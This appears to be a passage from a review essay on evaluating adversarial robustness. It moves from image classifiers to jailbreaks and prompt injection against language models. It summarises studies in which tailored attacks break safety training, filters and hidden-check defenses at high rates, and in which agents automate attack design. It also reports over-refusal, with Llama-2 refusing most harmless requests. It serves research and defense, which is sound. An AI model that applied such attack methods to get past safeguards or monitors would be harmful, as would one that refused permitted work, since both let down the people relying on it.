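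RobustBench is still in use, though its growth seems to have slowed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models in its four rankings for small, deliberate changes to images. The entries for CIFAR-10 date from 2018 to 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 cap had 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 66.56% in 2021. It classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack remains a stronger test than plain PGD. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one RobustBench model kept 48.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after 100 rounds of PGD, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

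A high score, however, covers only a narrow threat. An attacker might rotate an image, change its colours or put a sticker on an object, and these changes can exceed a small limit on how much each pixel may change. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging type. Croce and colleagues agree that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. The objection applies equally to Tramèr and colleagues, who used the same kind of limits in all thirteen case studies. A tailored attack measures robustness more accurately under a given threat model, but it does not make that threat model more realistic.

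### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr's and Croce's teams both found that their tailored attacks consisted mostly of familiar parts, which suggests that a computer could search for the right combination. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that does this. The program first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients with approximations. It then tries combinations of attacks, losses and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images. After choosing one attack, it looks for another that works on the images the first one missed.

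Yao and colleagues' program automates part of the work of tailoring an attack to each defense, but it can only combine components that people have already given it. On 10 of 24 defenses, it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues considered it out of reach at the time to fully automate the invention of truly new attacks.

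Language models that write and run code offer a more flexible approach. Carlini and Tramèr, who both co-wrote the 2020 paper, helped create a benchmark for this approach, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It contains 51 implementations of image defenses from published research and 24 tidier versions written as exercises. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return copies of the images altered by no more than a fixed amount. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

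The agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in the first version of the paper, it got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, attacked 13 successfully with a single gradient step, and broke 11 with full PGD. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. But the agent also never found a way around misleading gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues thought human judgement was essential for that part of the job.

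The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher figures. Several agents together broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. The benchmark's standard is also loose. An agent that halves a defense's accuracy has shown that the defense is weak, but the defense's true robust accuracy may still be far lower than the accuracy measured under that attack.

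The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was therefore too strong, though the image benchmark doesn't settle how much of an expert's work agents can replace. In *Claudini* (2026), agents went further, devising algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated adaptive attack as the minimum test of a defense, a role Croce and Hein had given to a fixed set of four attacks.

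## Does the argument hold for safety-trained language models?

Developers train safety-aligned language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply anyway, and an attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it gets the model to comply. As with images, the measured rate is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since a better attacker might achieve a higher rate.

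### What changes from images to text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models have made adversarial robustness harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. Image researchers limit the change to each pixel because the right answer depends on the picture, and replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. A language model, however, should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write or at what length. Researchers therefore lose the common standard that 8/255 gave them.

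Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images. Gradients are a poor guide because a word can only be swapped for another word, while a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Simple programs such as PGD found better attacks on images than any human could, but Rando and colleagues write that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts.

It is also hard to tell whether an attack worked, because somebody has to judge whether the model's output is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A simple text-matching rule agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, missed 60.9% of the harmful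 ones. The best judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the examples. A reported success therefore no longer proves that an attack worked, as it did for images.

Finally, companies can change closed models without telling anyone, so a result may be impossible to repeat. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic redeployed it on July 1 with that jailbreak addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. An attack success rate measured in early June might not apply to the July system.

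Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is still hard to define what counts as revealing it or to test that a model never will.

### The 2024 study of tailored attacks

Croce's main contribution to this debate is *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), a study with two colleagues at EPFL. They tested models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 50 harmful requests, tailoring their attacks to each model but not to each request. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak.

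The tailored attacks succeeded on all 50 requests for nearly every model. Earlier attacks had succeeded 30% of the time on Llama-2-Chat-13B and 38% on the 70B version, though on different requests. Comparing attacks within the study is cleaner because the requests and the judge stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed their basic attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it succeeded every time. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of that attack on other models and of the attack tailored to each one.

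| Model | Attack developed on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 96 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 100 |

Testing with only the first attack would have made GPT-4o and Llama-2-Chat-7B look perfectly robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing with even a large suite of static attacks can significantly overestimate robustness, and that no single approach worked well enough on every model. They recommend combining static and adaptive methods and looking for weaknesses specific to each model.

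Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures say nothing about how safe today's systems are. They remain useful as evidence about testing.

### R2D2, a model trained against one attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which applies the adversarial training used for image classifiers to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The training attack was GCG, a gradient-based search for harmful inputs. GCG took 20 minutes to produce each input, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 inputs and used GCG to improve a few of them at each of 500 training steps. The training lowered the probability of the compliant answer GCG targeted, raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

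The training worked well against GCG, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the two Llama 2 models that came closest. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. In the same comparison, two methods that use a second language model to write the attacks succeeded on 48% and 61% of requests. Mazeika and colleagues warned that training might need to include several different attacks for its benefits to generalise.

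The attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues tailored to R2D2 reached a 100% success rate. Tailored attacks usually also use more computation, which could explain part of their advantage. For R2D2, however, the attack's design mattered far more than the amount of computation. The higher-computation version of the basic attack, which had reached 100% on Llama-2-Chat, reached only 12% on R2D2. An attack designed for R2D2 reached 90% with little computation, and more computation raised that to 100%.

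An image defense can fit a single test in the same way. For example, the MNIST network whose accuracy collapsed under Croce's l2 attack had trained only against l∞ changes, though l2 changes were outside its threat model. That excuse doesn't apply to R2D2, because users can type whatever they like, so its threat model includes every kind of jailbreak.

### How far to trust the 100% figures

The rise from 61% to 100% on R2D2 does not measure the improvement exactly, because the 61% comes from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge. The 8%, 12%, 90% and 100% figures share the same requests and judge, and they support the same conclusion. With only 50 requests, each counts for 2 percentage points, but gaps of this size are too large to be due to chance.

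The reliability of the GPT-4 judge is a more serious concern. Andriushchenko and colleagues read the outputs and found multiple false positives for one model, Claude 2.1, so its reported 100% attack success rate is unreliable. Reaching that figure took up to 100 restarts, and each one was another chance for a false positive. To check that their attacks were not just overfit to GPT-4's judgments, they also ran three other judges, which gave near-perfect success rates in almost all cases.

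Even a score of 10 does not always mean that the answer would help an attacker. HarmBench counts a serious attempt as a success even if, for example, its code is wrong, to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. This caveat may matter less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a jailbreak does not take away a frontier model's abilities.

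### JailbreakBench and the limits of a fixed benchmark

Croce also co-authored JailbreakBench, which is meant to make such tests comparable. It fixes the judge, the model settings, the way of counting successes and a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. It stores the successful attack inputs so that others can repeat the results. Its public ranking uses code from RobustBench, which runs the same attack on every model. JailbreakBench standardises the defenses but leaves the choice of attack open, because Chao and colleagues expect different defenses to need different attacks.

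A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so the benchmark includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, so its 0% attack success rate against one common method reflects excessive caution as well as good safety training. Chao and colleagues flag any entry that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. They also bar attackers and defenders from using the official judge, since either could learn to exploit its mistakes.

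The first results for defenses came from reusing attacks developed against the undefended models. SmoothLLM, which runs a model on several randomly altered copies of the input, cut GCG's success rate on the Vicuna model from 80% to 4%, but the attack from the EPFL study still succeeded 68% of the time. Chao and colleagues state that these transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and that a proper test needs an attack tailored to the defense.

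A fixed benchmark can show that a known attack still works, but it can't show that a model would resist a new one. The stored attacks also become a weaker test once developers train on them, a use that Chao and colleagues encourage. The original version of their benchmark covers only text, and it bars some kinds of access that companies gave their customers at the time.

Croce has continued to build benchmarks, including OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark he co-authored on the safety of agents that operate a computer. He now describes his main subject as multimodal foundation models, which handle images as well as text. This includes their vulnerability to jailbreaks and to backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). The older image attacks matter again for these models, since HarmBench found that PGD succeeded relatively often on image inputs. When Croce moved to Finland, Aalto University's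 *The research puzzle* reported that he was keen to extend his work on robustness benchmarks to generative AI.

### A larger test of the same thesis

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defenses. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

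| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% on MELON |

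MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the new attack raised it to 96%. The results for MELON best show how much knowledge of a defense helps an attacker. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information about how it works.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants broke every task in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. The automated search had therefore missed real weaknesses. The comparison does not show that a typical expert beats automated search, because hundreds of people had more chances than one program.

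These results strongly support Croce's argument, but they aren't fully independent of the earlier work, because Carlini and Tramèr, who broke the thirteen image defenses in 2020, also co-wrote this paper. The success rates come from several benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues also attacked each defense with almost no concern for the resources used, because they wanted to know whether it could be broken, not how hard that would be.

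### The defenders' reply

Companies combine safety training with filters on inputs and outputs, and they can monitor users and suspend accounts. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues recommended layering defenses this way. On this view, a defense that a determined expert can break may still be worth having if it stops careless attackers and makes the expert's work slow, expensive and easy to notice.

Suppose an attacker needs 50 attempts and a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets through unnoticed only about 8% of the time. An academic test that allows unlimited attempts does not measure this protection.

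Nasr and colleagues accept part of the reply, calling filters a useful but limited part of a broader defense. But their attacks also got past several filters combined, so adding layers does not automatically solve the problem. Rando and colleagues object that complicated, secret systems are harder for outsiders to test, so they may hide weaknesses instead of removing them. They add that even rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

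There is good evidence that jailbreaks now take more effort to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses expert attackers who develop jailbreaks for the systems they test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

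This protection varies by type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of dangerous requests.

FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Cost is a more useful measure than pass or fail, but it has the same weakness as robust accuracy, because a better attack might break the two most resistant models for less.

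### Static and responsive attacks on 2026 models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static attacks with attacks that adapt to a model's answers. It tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, agreed that it was harmful.

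Static disguises of the request succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while the strongest responsive attack succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. These figures exaggerate the gap because Franco tried six disguises for each request and counted every attempt. But even if each static success on Opus 4.8 was on a different request, the static attacks would have broken 1.0% of requests, about an eighth of what the responsive attack broke. Testing with static attacks alone would have greatly overstated the models' safety.

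Franco calls the responsive attacks adaptive, but they are general methods that nobody designed for these models. A tailored attack might succeed more often. But he left out the filters and monitoring of a full commercial system, which would lower the success rate. His results somewhat weaken the argument from monitoring, since most successful attacks needed only one or two rounds of revision, so a monitor would have few chances to detect them.

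The success rates depend heavily on how many judges must agree. For Opus 4.8, the combined rate for the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models was 5.8% when four of the five judges had to agree, but only 1.4% when all five did. Refusals also affect the rates. Fable 5 answered just 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the strongest attack succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

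The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, did worst, with a combined rate of 8.2% compared with 2.7% for Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the test on Fable 5, so some of the increase may come from the attacker. But Fable 5.1 was less vulnerable than Fable 5 to the strongest attack on requests involving child safety, which a stronger attacker would not explain. Robustness can improve for one kind of harm and worsen for another between versions, so developers need to repeat these tests for every release.
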